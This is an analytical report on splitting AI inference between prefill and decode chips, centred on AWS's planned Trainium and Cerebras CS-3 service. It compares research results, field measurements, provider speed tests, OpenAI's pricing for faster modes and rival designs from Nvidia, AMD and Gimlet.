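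The engineering is as relevant to AWS as the results. Tenstorrent's chips store the KV cache as 8-bit numbers in small square tiles, while the A100 needs 16-bit numbers in rows. Wei and colleagues sent the cache in its original form and converted it on the A100, using circuits that decode hardly uses. The conversion took about 1.5 milliseconds per request, compared with 72 milliseconds for a simple version. They also had to modify the prefill software so that it reported when each layer was finished, and write faster code to copy the cache out of the Tenstorrent chips. After these changes, the answers scored as well as before on standard tests. Trainium and the CS-3 also work best with different number formats, so AWS and Cerebras face much the same work, and the Shanghai system suggests it is manageable.

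Wei and colleagues switched off the reuse of cached prompts in every system because their prefill software didn't support it. This limits the comparison with coding agents, which rely heavily on cached prompts.

*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) studied an unusual chip for decode, whereas the Shanghai system used one for prefill. It compared a rack of 72 Groq cards with a single A100 on Llama2-7B, about the largest model the rack could hold. Groq's chips, like Cerebras's, keep the whole model in SRAM.

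The A100 took 0.1 seconds to read a 1,600-token prompt, and the Groq rack took 4.1 seconds. In decode, the rack needed 3 milliseconds per token for one user and the A100 needed 12 to 14. The researchers calculated how the two machines would perform together over a 25-gigabit network, but never connected them. Adding up their measurements gives the following times for a whole request.

| Prompt and answer | A100 alone | Groq rack alone | A100 for prefill, Groq for decode |
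|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens each | 1.2 s | 0.55 s | 0.34 s |
| 1,600 tokens each | 21.9 s | 9.0 s | 5.3 s |

Compared with the A100 alone, the pair is faster whenever

prompt tokens × transfer time per token < answer tokens × time saved per token

On the 25-gigabit network, the A100 alone is faster than the split setup only if the prompt is more than about 42 to 52 times as long as the answer. The same test applies to AWS's design. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a 16-bit cache, one EFA card needs about 6.6 microseconds to send the cache for each prompt token. If Trainium alone generated 200 tokens per second and the CS-3 generated 2,000, the split would save 4.5 milliseconds per answer token. It would be faster than Trainium alone until the prompt was nearly 700 times as long as the answer.

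The split saves no decode time compared with a CS-3 working alone. It is faster overall only if Trainium can process the prompt and send the cache before the CS-3 would have finished processing the prompt itself. Usami and colleagues found that their pair always beat the Groq rack alone, but that result depends on Groq's software, which processed prompts one token at a time, whereas a CS-3 processes many prompt tokens in parallel.

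The study also doesn't support a claim about capacity. The Groq rack could serve only one user at a time, because a second user's cache might not fit in its memory. With more than four users, the single A100 produced more tokens per second than all 72 cards, and with 32 users and short texts it produced more than six times as many. Paired with one rack, the A100 would also have been idle most of the time. Based on the measured times, it could have supplied 18 to 47 racks.

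### Experiments on a Cerebras wafer

He, Huang and colleagues ran the WaferLLM experiments on the WSE-2, one generation older than the WSE-3 in the AWS announcement. Besides the 72-billion-parameter model, they ran Llama3-8B, which reached 2,700 tokens per second for one user. They also tested the basic operation of decode by itself, which is multiplying a weight matrix by one token's numbers. The wafer was 606 times as fast as a GPU at this operation and 22 times as energy-efficient. For complete models, it was 39 times as fast and 1.7 times as energy-efficient.

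For a complete model, the wafer is still much faster but barely more energy-efficient. This is a reason to use it only for work where speed matters and to move everything else to cheaper machines. WaferLLM used only the wafer and did not test dividing the work this way.

The closest published match to the AWS design is *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (2026), which considers GPUs for prefill and a wafer for decode. The GPU processed prompts faster than the wafer at every length. In decode, the GPU's time per step rose from tens to hundreds of milliseconds as the context lengthened, while the wafer's stayed in the tens of microseconds.

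Taken literally, the wafer's time implies at least 10,000 tokens per second for each user. WaferLLM needed about 370 microseconds per token for a model with only 8 billion parameters, so the new figure probably describes a very small model or one part of a larger one. That makes it a poor forecast for Bedrock. The pattern is more credible than the number because it agrees with the MeshRT measurements.

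*Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* adds two results relevant to Cerebras's advice. The wafer needs more simultaneous work than a GPU to keep its cores busy, so it is better suited to large workloads. The best ratio of GPUs to wafers changes with the lengths of prompts and answers, which favors workloads where those lengths stay stable.

No published experiment appears to pair Trainium with a wafer-scale chip. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists the AWS and Cerebras service among the year's designs that separate prefill from decode. It repeats the fivefold figure but describes it as a vendor's claim that the researchers did not test.

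The GPU experiments are an imperfect substitute, partly because their speed requirements are so low. DistServe and Mooncake counted a request as successful if the user received 5 to 10 tokens per second, and the Shanghai system's limits equate to 4 to 17. A customer of the AWS service would expect a hundred times as much. At 2,000 tokens per second, even a 50-millisecond interruption is long enough to generate 100 tokens, so collisions that would not count as failures in the GPU experiments could matter a great deal on a CS-3.

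They also use a different baseline. Compared with chunked prefill on GPUs, separation often gained less than a factor of two. Cerebras's figure of five doesn't conflict with this, because it compares the split with CS-3s that run both stages, and those spend far more of their time on prefill than GPUs do. A customer choosing between the split service and a rack of modern GPUs would need a direct comparison of the two, which neither Cerebras nor AWS has published.

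## Measurements of Cerebras systems in service

The closest thing to a field test of the fivefold claim took place on Saturday 14 November 2026, when Cerebras moved prefill for GPT-OSS-120B from CS-3 systems to AMD GPUs and left decode on the CS-3s. The change applied to an endpoint (the address to which a customer's program sends its requests) that many Cerebras customers share.

### The switch to AMD chips for prefill

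Talpade charts the endpoint's throughput per megawatt from 14:15 to 18:30. After the switch, it reaches five times its earlier level. Talpade reports no loss in the speed of each answer.

Because the requests came from real customers, this is in one respect better evidence than a laboratory test. The routing, prefill software and cache transfer all had to work together on live traffic, and network delays did not cancel out the gain. But Cerebras measured one model on one endpoint for about four hours, including the time before the switch, and compared the result only with its own earlier setup.

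Throughput on a live endpoint also depends on demand, so output could have risen fivefold only if requests had been waiting or Cerebras had been turning them away. Otherwise, power use must have fallen, with fewer machines serving the same traffic. Either would be a real gain, but if the CS-3s were not fully loaded before the switch, running the same requests on fewer of them would have raised throughput per megawatt even without AMD's chips. Talpade doesn't give the number of tokens or megawatts, or say whether the power was metered or taken from the machines' ratings.

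Cerebras did not publish the ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens either. By the earlier estimate, a fivefold gain would require a ratio of about eleven to one, assuming nothing is cached and AMD's chips are as efficient as Nvidia's H200. GPT-OSS-120B often reasons at length before answering, which lowers the ratio. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models and the companies that host them, uses a 10,000-token prompt in its speed test. The timings in its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* imply about 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, a ratio of four to one. On the same assumptions, such traffic would give a gain of about 2.7 times. The endpoint's customers may have sent much longer prompts, as coding agents do, or asked for less reasoning. Freeing memory on the CS-3s for more users' caches may also have helped.

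Cerebras cited a fivefold gain for Trainium in March, long before the measurement. In July, when the AMD systems were not yet in Cerebras's data centers, its chief marketing officer, Julie Choi, described the AMD pairing as "one plus one equals five X", and SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026) reported a fivefold gain per watt. Two prefill chips of different efficiency are unlikely to produce the same gain on the same traffic, so five looks more like a round figure for a favorable workload than a property of the design. QCon SF's summary of Nancy Zheng's talk, given two days after the switch, uses the more careful "up to 5x".

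Cerebras published no cost per token and no comparison with GPUs alone. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* gives both for an AMD GPU running the same model. With prompts eight times as long as answers and 50 tokens per second for each user, one GPU processes 38,497 tokens per second, at $0.011 per million tokens. That total probably includes prompt tokens, since the GPU would otherwise be generating answers for 770 users at once. If so, it generates about 4,300 output tokens per second, or roughly two million per second per megawatt, assuming each GPU and its share of the server draw 2 kilowatts.

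For the same mix of prompts and answers, the rates in the MeshRT paper by He, Xu and colleagues work out to about 150,000 output tokens per second per megawatt for CS-3s working alone. A fivefold gain from the split would bring that to about 770,000. By this rough estimate, GPUs alone would still produce almost three times as many tokens per megawatt, but each user would receive text at less than a tenth of the speed.

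No second measurement of this kind exists yet. *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Cerebras and Nvidia gave no benchmarks or power figures when they announced their own split system on 1 December. Customer deployments have started, according to Peddie's *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (2026), so results may follow. Cerebras also plans to extend the split to hundreds of megawatts in its own cloud and at partners by the end of 2027. That would cover far more varied traffic than the existing measurement, which was taken on one Saturday afternoon.

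### Independent speed tests of GPT-OSS-120B

Cerebras, Amazon Bedrock and many others host GPT-OSS-120B, so they can be compared directly. The first three columns of figures below are medians over 72 hours from the undated snapshot with 10,000-token prompts. The last column gives the average time to complete a task in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of knowledge, coding and office work. It comes from the firm's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, whose most recent dated figures are from 26 October 2026.

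| Provider | Output speed (tokens per second) | Wait for first token (seconds) | Reasoning and 500-token answer, including the wait (seconds) | Time per task (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 1,851 | 0.49 | 1.84 | 0.9 |
| SambaNova | 710 | 1.40 | 4.93 | 3.0 |
| Groq | 478 | 0.67 | 5.90 | 3.7 |
| Google Vertex | 423 | 0.39 | 6.30 | 6.3 |
| Microsoft Azure | 305 | 1.01 | 9.19 | 3.8 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 105 | 1.03 | 24.74 | 11.2 |

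Cerebras generated text nearly 18 times as fast as Bedrock and finished tasks about 12 times as fast, but it had the highest cost per task of the 15 providers. A Bedrock customer could therefore notice a very large increase in speed if AWS moved this model to CS-3s.

Cerebras's speed was still well below what it had advertised. Cerebras (2025) offered the model at 3,000 tokens per second when OpenAI released it, but Artificial Analysis measured 1,748 in late September 2026, under 60% of that. Artificial Analysis tests from outside, while other customers are using the same endpoint, so its figure is closer to what a buyer would experience.

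The wait for the first token matters more when the answer itself takes so little time. It made up 27% of the total time on Cerebras, compared with 4% on Bedrock. Coding agents send much longer prompts than the test does. If the wait grew in proportion to prompt length, a Cerebras user would wait nearly five seconds for the first token after sending an uncached coding prompt of median length (96,300 tokens). Generating 1,000 tokens would then take about half a second. Faster prefill on other chips could shorten the wait considerably, even including the time to transfer the cache. Talpade reports no time to first token before or after the November switch, so it is unclear whether the switch shortened the wait for users. All the dated independent measurements are from before the switch.

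### Larger models

GPT-OSS-120B is sixteen months old and small by current standards. Many of the models AWS would want to offer at high speed are larger, and Cerebras systems run larger models more slowly.

Cerebras (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second on its systems on 6 May 2026. This was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU cloud and 23 times that of the median provider. With a 10,000-token prompt, the whole response took 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the model developer's own service. Cerebras used the model's original 4-bit weights, did the arithmetic at 16 bits, and used a smaller model to draft tokens ahead. The test used a private endpoint, which may have had little other traffic, and Cerebras offered the model only to companies in trials.

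For comparison, Cerebras cites Artificial Analysis speeds of 181 tokens per second for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and around 60 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI has put two of its models on Cerebras hardware. The first was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. In exchange for that speed, users got a less capable model than the full GPT-5.3-Codex, a difference that comes from the model rather than the chip. The investment firm Activant Capital puts Spark's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, at about 56%, while the full GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72%.

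With GPT-5.6 Sol, customers no longer had to choose a weaker model to get faster output. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras machines, up to 14 times the standard speed for the same model. These figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

Whole tasks sped up less than that. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office work, in which tasks finished 5.6 times as fast as with standard Sol, with no loss of quality. If writing was 14 times as fast, a task that had taken 56 minutes would have included about 49.5 minutes of writing and 6.5 minutes of everything else, such as reading prompts and running tools. Ultrafast cuts the writing to 3.5 minutes, so the task takes ten. Faster writing can't shorten the other 6.5 minutes, which are now almost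 two-thirds of the total. Doubling the writing speed, as the CS-4 should, would save less than two more minutes.

Er also compares Sol Ultrafast with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with similar accuracy. This is weaker evidence about the hardware because the models and the software that ran them were different, and a model that reasons more briefly finishes sooner on any chip.

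All of OpenAI's and Cerebras's figures for Sol are also either maximums or results from a limited preview. Speeds can fall after a fast service opens. Xie, Nanos and colleagues saw the speed of Claude Opus 4.6's fast mode drop from over 100 tokens per second to about 70.

### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives at most 15 times the speed

In its prospectus, Cerebras claims that its systems answer "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU systems on open models. It also states that its chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. The speed ratio is much smaller than the bandwidth ratio because a GPU service combines the bandwidth of many chips, while communication between cores keeps the Cerebras chip from using more than a small part of its own.

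Even 15 is near the top of the range. The table leaves out SambaNova and Groq, which make their own chips, and lists the fastest remaining competitor for each open model. The figures for the low-reasoning setting come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and those for Llama 4 Maverick come from a May 2025 Cerebras announcement.

| Model | Cerebras (tokens per second) | Compared with | Ratio |
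|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 | Nvidia Blackwell, 1,038 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 1,652 | Eigen AI, 681 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 1,851 | Google Vertex, 423 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | fastest GPU cloud, about 146 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | OpenAI's standard mode, about 54 | up to 14 |

The ratio depends heavily on whether the competitor's system was set up for speed or for low cost. Most providers put many users in each batch to keep costs down, so a comparison with them reflects that choice as well as the chip. The Llama figure is low because Nvidia's system was tuned for speed. In the same tests, Amazon's service reached 290 tokens per second, and Cerebras was almost nine times as fast.

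According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), the Ultrafast mode of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and is up to eight times as fast as its standard mode. Harris gives no speed in tokens per second, and the standard modes of Astra and Sol may differ. Even so, part of Sol's fourteenfold gain probably came from serving fewer people at once, which GPUs can also do.

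The comparison could soon move in Cerebras's favor again. All the Cerebras results in the table predate the CS-4, which Xie, Shan and colleagues expect to be twice as fast per user as the CS-3.

### Output quality

A host can make a model's answers worse by rounding its weights too coarsely or setting it up badly. Artificial Analysis checks for this by running the same questions on each provider's endpoint and on a reference copy of the model. The questions test expert knowledge, reasoning over long documents and the use of software tools. In the October results for GPT-OSS-120B, Cerebras got 92% of the reference copy's score and Bedrock got 104%. In the undated snapshot, which used an earlier version of the test, Cerebras got 87% and Bedrock 101%.

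A provider can't be better than an exact copy of the model, so Bedrock's 104% gives some idea of the noise. Cerebras's shortfall is larger than that and appears in both versions. It is still weak evidence about the wafers, because Google Vertex scored only 78% and Together AI 81%, and settings can affect scores as much as chips do. Cerebras scored higher than Amazon in an older test of the same model on a mathematics competition, with a median of 93.3% against 83.3%, according to an Artificial Analysis chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in August 2025.

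AWS would nevertheless have to investigate the cause before moving a model to the new service, because customers who switched from ordinary Bedrock to the fast version would expect the same answers. The existing tests also don't cover errors from converting the KV cache between the two chips' number formats. Talpade gives no accuracy results for the November system.

### Limits on context length and availability

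The public comparisons also leave out very long requests, which strain Cerebras's hardware most. GPT-OSS-120B accepts at most 131,000 tokens on any provider's service, so the comparisons don't show any disadvantage from the wafer's small memory. The limit matters more with other models. Codex-Spark accepted only text at launch, and its 128,000-token context was too short for almost half of the coding-agent requests that Xie, Nanos and colleagues collected.

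Cerebras's shared service offers few models. Artificial Analysis lists only GPT-OSS-120B, at two reasoning settings, and Cerebras's documentation also lists Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. The shared service has rate limits, and customers who want other models, reserved capacity or a guaranteed level of service have to buy Cerebras's dedicated plan. In the October results, 0.7% of test requests to the shared service failed, compared with 3.4% on Bedrock.

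Capacity is scarcest for the most capable model. OpenAI opened Sol's Ultrafast mode to a small group of customers, and its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* states that OpenAI will choose among applicants by workload and availability. More capacity would be useful here even if answers came no faster. It is unknown whether the gain would be fivefold for a model of Sol's size, because Cerebras has published a before-and-after result only for GPT-OSS-120B. Bedrock customers have even less information about Amazon's Nova models, because neither Amazon nor Cerebras has published their speed on Cerebras hardware.

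## What prices and rival designs show about demand for speed

Faster answers and higher capacity help AWS only if customers will pay enough for speed to cover its cost. OpenAI now sells some of its models at several speeds, each with its own price, so its price list is the best public evidence of what speed might be worth.

### What speed costs

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives the widest price range for GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer who needs an answer immediately will soon pay twelve times as much per token as one who can wait for a batch job.

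| How the model runs | Output price per million tokens | Relative to Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

The older GPT-6 Astra costs six times as much in Ultrafast mode as in Standard, at $300 per million output tokens instead of $50, and Harris says it runs up to eight times as fast. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price. In both cases the price multiple is a little lower than the maximum speed multiple, at 75% of it for Ultrafast and 80% for Fast.

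Anthropic also charges more for speed. Its fast mode for Claude ran Opus 4.6 at about 2.5 times the model's standard 68.2 tokens per second, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. Cerebras was the fastest of the 15 GPT-OSS-120B hosts that Artificial Analysis compared, and it had the highest cost per task.

None of these figures is the price of a frontier model on Cerebras hardware. Collab365's *A 14x faster model tier is coming* noted that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Cerebras machines in August without publishing a price. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia GPUs, so its sixfold price is evidence about demand for speed in general.

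A more practical measure is the price of an hour saved. Suppose GPT-6 Astra generates 50 tokens per second in standard mode, close to the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. A million tokens then take 5.6 hours. Fast mode, if it also runs at 2.5 times the speed, takes 2.2 hours and costs $50 more than standard mode, or $15 per hour saved. Ultrafast takes 42 minutes and costs $250 more than standard mode. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast saves another hour and a half for $200, or about $130 per hour.

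Customers pay more than this for coding agents, because OpenAI applies the same multiple to the tokens a model reads. At GPT-6 Astra's standard prices, a 1,000-token answer to a 96,300-token prompt, 90% of it cached, accounts for only about a fifth of the bill. In Ultrafast mode, the prompt also costs six times as much, although the gain in speed applies to the answer. The table assumes that every model writes 50 tokens per second in Standard and 400 in Ultrafast, and it excludes charges for storing the cache.

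| Model | Standard price per request | Ultrafast price per request | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.23 | $1.40 | $240 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, until the end of February | $0.15 | $0.46 | $62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, from March | $0.15 | $0.91 | $156 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.04 | $0.23 | $39 |

Many programmers cost their employers more than $39 an hour, but few cost as much as $240. On these assumptions, paying for speed makes sense for routine programming with the cheaper model. With GPT-6 Astra, it makes sense only when the delay itself is expensive.

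The premium also has to make up for the lower output of fast hardware. Based on the earlier rough estimates for GPT-OSS-120B, tokens from the split system would have to sell for 2.6 times as much as tokens from GPUs tuned for capacity to bring in the same revenue per megawatt. Tokens from CS-3s working alone would have to sell for 13 times as much.

Price multiples of three and six are high enough for the split system but much too low for CS-3s alone. If the estimates are even roughly right, AWS and Cerebras need the split system to make fast service profitable at prices close to OpenAI's. However, the estimates cover only one fairly small model and leave out the purchase price of the machines.

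List prices show what OpenAI asks for each speed, but the company doesn't publish how many tokens it sells at each one. Its half-price offer on GPT-6.2 may mean that demand doesn't far exceed capacity, or that OpenAI wants developers to build products that depend on Ultrafast before the price doubles. Wider access is a better sign of demand. In August OpenAI limited Ultrafast to a small group of customers, and by October it was selling the Astra version through its API.

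### The case that agents make speed valuable

Sean Lie, co-founder and chief technology officer of Cerebras, says coding has "completely transformed the importance of speed" (Burke, 2026, *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*). An agent works in many steps, and each can start only after the previous one finishes, so a delay that hardly matters in a single answer can add up to many minutes over a hundred steps.

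Andy Hock, Cerebras's chief strategy officer, adds that one question to an agent can start many more agents (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic workflows make speed a requirement, says Cerebras*). This is a weaker argument for fast chips, because agents working in parallel don't wait for each other, and a customer can sometimes run ten slow agents instead of one fast one. Speed matters most when one agent needs another's result.

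In its March post, Cerebras wrote that agentic coding produces about 15 times as many tokens per query as chat. The origin of the figure is unclear, and Hock gave no multiple when he made a similar case in October. If it is about right, it explains why the company aims for such large speed gains. A 500-token chat answer takes about nine seconds at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard 54 tokens per second. Fifteen times as many tokens take two minutes and 19 seconds at that speed, but only ten seconds at 750 tokens per second, which is about as long as the chat answer takes at the standard speed.

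Some users describe the same effect. Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, told Er that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else. John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants at the trading firm Jane Street, told OpenAI that the speed lets developers work with the model in a more focused way. Both have direct experience, but the sellers chose whom to quote, and neither user gave a measurement.

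The argument for speed is strongest when an answer quickly loses value. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs and decide what to check next. OpenAI also suggests it for suspicious payments, voice calls and shoppers who may abandon a purchase. Its researchers used to run a batch of experiments overnight and can now get through several rounds in a working day.

### How much faster a long task gets

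Faster decode shortens only the time an agent spends writing. If writing takes up a share *w* of a task and becomes *s* times as fast, then

speedup of the whole task = 1/[(1 − *w*) + *w*/*s*]

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a coding agent takes an hour to fix a bug. It writes for 36 minutes, spends six minutes reading prompts, and waits 18 minutes for tests and other tools. Writing takes 60% of the time, as shown in the middle row of the table. The other rows show hour-long tasks with more and less writing.

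| Share of time spent writing | Total with writing 2.5 times as fast (minutes) | 8 times as fast | 14 times as fast | Instant writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.6 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 6 |
| 60% | 38.4 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 24 |
| 30% | 49.2 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 42 |

In the middle row, Fast mode's 2.5-times speedup saves almost 22 minutes. Increasing the speedup to eight times saves ten more minutes, and increasing it from eight to 14 times saves only another two. Cerebras's own test on office work, where writing apparently took about 88% of the time, is close to the top row. A software project whose tests run for half an hour would be nearer the bottom.

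If its baseline speed is again 50 tokens per second, the agent writes about 108,000 tokens in those 36 minutes. With requests like the one priced above, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast would save 31.5 minutes and add about $126 to the bill. The time saved is well worth that much when a large online shop is down, but not when the agent is fixing a minor bug.

The AWS design could also shorten the six minutes of reading if Trainium processes prompts faster than the chips it replaces, but it can't shorten the 18 minutes spent on tests and tools.

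Newer models lose less time to waiting, even at ordinary speeds. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a feature that lets the model keep reasoning, or call other tools, while one tool runs. If the agent in the example can write during nine of its 18 minutes of waiting, the standard task falls from 60 minutes to 51. If it writes 14 times as fast, all 2.6 minutes of writing fit into the waiting time, and the task takes 24 minutes. Faster writing then speeds up the task by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.3, because the overlap saves the slower model more time.

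### The case for cheap tokens

For much of the work that companies give language models, nobody is waiting for the result. Suppose a company wants to sort a million customer messages, with 100 tokens of output for each. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives GPT-6 Luna's price as $0.50 per million output tokens, so the output would cost $50. The same output from GPT-6 Astra would cost $5,000 in standard mode and $30,000 in Ultrafast. The company has no reason to pay more unless Luna makes costly mistakes.

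OpenAI's Fast mode guide similarly tells developers to avoid running large batch jobs in that mode, and in July the company recommended speed for complex work "when the premium is justified". Even Er, writing for Cerebras, suggests keeping standard processing for routine tasks that can run in parallel.

AWS also promotes low prices. On 21 August it passed on a cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $30 to $20 per million output tokens. *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the lower price as helpful for sustained, high-volume work. A month later OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at $10. As standard prices fall, fast modes also get cheaper in dollars, even if they still cost the same multiple of the standard price. GPT-6.1 Sol in Ultrafast mode costs $60, only twice what GPT-5.6 Sol cost at ordinary speed in early August.

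Customers can spend similar amounts on a more capable model or a faster one. For $50 or $60 per million output tokens, a customer can get GPT-6 Astra at standard speed or GPT-6.1 Sol in Ultrafast mode. OpenAI describes Sol as close to Astra in performance, so many customers might take the faster model. The choice is harder when the faster model is much less capable, as with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* describes as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. On one set of programming tasks, Spark's success rate was about 16 percentage points lower than the full model's.

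If each failure takes up 30 minutes of an engineer's time, Spark's extra failures add 4.8 minutes per task on average (16% of 30). Spark is worth using only if it saves more waiting time than that. It could do so on long tasks, or where automatic tests catch failures before an engineer sees them and the agent can try again. On short tasks, the model that fails less often saves more time overall, even if it is much slower.

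A better model may also need fewer tokens. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra got stronger results than earlier models in several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens, so its estimated cost per task was lower despite the higher price per token. Halving the number of output tokens saves as much generation time as doubling the speed, and it works on any chip.

Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, expects fast inference to grow from a niche into most of the market. "How big is the market for slow search?" he asked at an event during an Nvidia conference, according to Burke. Search is an imperfect comparison, because somebody is waiting for nearly every web search, while a company may not read the output of an overnight job for days. At three to six times the standard price, most such work will probably stay on slower machines, though fast service can still be profitable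 without it.

### What Nvidia, AMD and Gimlet built

Nvidia first responded to fast decode by making a deal worth about $20 billion with Groq, the other maker of SRAM-based chips discussed above. Burke calls it an acquisition in a heading and a "quasi-acquisition and technology licensing deal" in the text. The longer description seems more accurate because Groq was still hosting GPT-OSS-120B in Artificial Analysis' autumn results, which suggests that Nvidia didn't absorb the whole business.

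The deal gave Nvidia a decode chip for its Vera Rubin systems. Rubin GPUs handle prefill, and Groq's language processing units (LPUs) handle decode. In April, Burke expected these systems to ship during 2026.

Burke thinks Cerebras has the better decode hardware because a model with two trillion weights would need about 2,000 of Groq's LPUs but only 23 Cerebras wafers, and fewer chips mean fewer delays between them. Twenty-three wafers is a bare minimum, because at 4 bits each the weights fill 1,000 GB of the wafers' 1,012 GB, leaving almost no room for users' KV caches. A working system would need more wafers, but still far fewer chips than Groq's design.

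AMD invested in Cerebras in February 2026, and the two companies announced their partnership in July. *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* (Shilov, 2026) describes how the partnership pairs Cerebras's wafers with AMD's Helios, a rack-scale system that also contains EPYC processors. By November, AMD GPUs were doing prefill in Cerebras's cloud.

Gimlet Labs, a San Francisco company, writes software that sends each part of a model's work to the type of chip that suits it. In October it announced plans for 100 megawatts of Cerebras-powered capacity, according to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026). That could power at most about 3,700 CS-3s at 27 kilowatts each, and fewer because GPUs and cooling also need power. Gimlet is targeting speeds of up to 3,000 tokens per second. The combined system already runs for private customers,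 after several quarters of joint work.

The partnership with Nvidia followed on 1 December. Nvidia supplies its GB300 NVL72 racks for prefill and its Dynamo software to coordinate the two stages, and CS-3s handle decode. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* that the cache travels over RoCE, the Ethernet standard for RDMA, which Amazon's EFA cards don't use. The companies did not disclose financial terms, but Cerebras's shares rose 18–21% in pre-market trading, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). Investors clearly thought Nvidia's support mattered, but the rise is poor evidence about the engineering.

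| Design | Prefill chip | Decode chip | Network between them | Availability in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Cerebras | Trainium3 | CS-3 | EFA | expected on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027 |
| AMD and Cerebras | AMD GPUs | CS-3 | not published | in production in Cerebras's cloud |
| Nvidia and Cerebras | Nvidia GB300 | CS-3 | RDMA over Ethernet (RoCE) | due in Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026; some customer deployments under way |
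| Gimlet and Cerebras | GPUs | Cerebras wafers | not published | private deployments; 100 megawatts planned |
| Nvidia with Groq technology | Nvidia Rubin | Groq LPUs | within Nvidia's rack-scale system | expected in 2026, as of April |

### What the rival designs mean for AWS

These projects make it much more likely that the basic idea works. Companies with different prefill chips all chose to run decode on a chip with its memory on board, and at least one of the systems serves the public. But four of the five rows involve Cerebras, which has an interest in selling the design to everyone, so they aren't independent evidence. Nvidia's work with Groq is stronger evidence, because Nvidia makes the leading GPUs and still paid about $20 billion for a different way to decode. Amazon's decision to build its own SRAM decode chip also supports the idea.

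None of the rivals uses Trainium or EFA, the two parts AWS must make work. A successful cache transfer over RoCE shows that CS-3s can accept a cache from another company's machine at useful speed, but not how well Trainium3 does prefill or how well the transfer works over Amazon's network. The AMD version provides the best support for the fivefold claim, because Talpade reported a gain of that size per megawatt in service. The gain with Trainium3 could be larger or smaller, depending on the prefill chip's efficiency. Nvidia and Cerebras published no benchmarks with their announcement.

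GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast weakens the case for all of these designs. It sells at six times the standard price, and Harris credits its speed to Blackwell GPUs and better software and does not mention a separate decode chip. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, expects Astra's skill at writing GPU software to improve both the speed and cost of Nvidia's hardware. If GPUs are fast enough for most customers who pay extra, the market for wafers shrinks to those who need even more speed. Nvidia and Cerebras describe their joint system as being for "the premium range of the inference market".

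AWS was the first cloud provider to announce Cerebras's split design, but it led only in announcing it, and the AMD version ended that lead in November. Nvidia's version should also reach the public before Bedrock's does. Other data-center operators can now adopt the split design too, because Cerebras offers a reference design for connecting its systems to Nvidia GPUs in one cluster. Many operators already own such GPUs, while only Amazon has Trainium.

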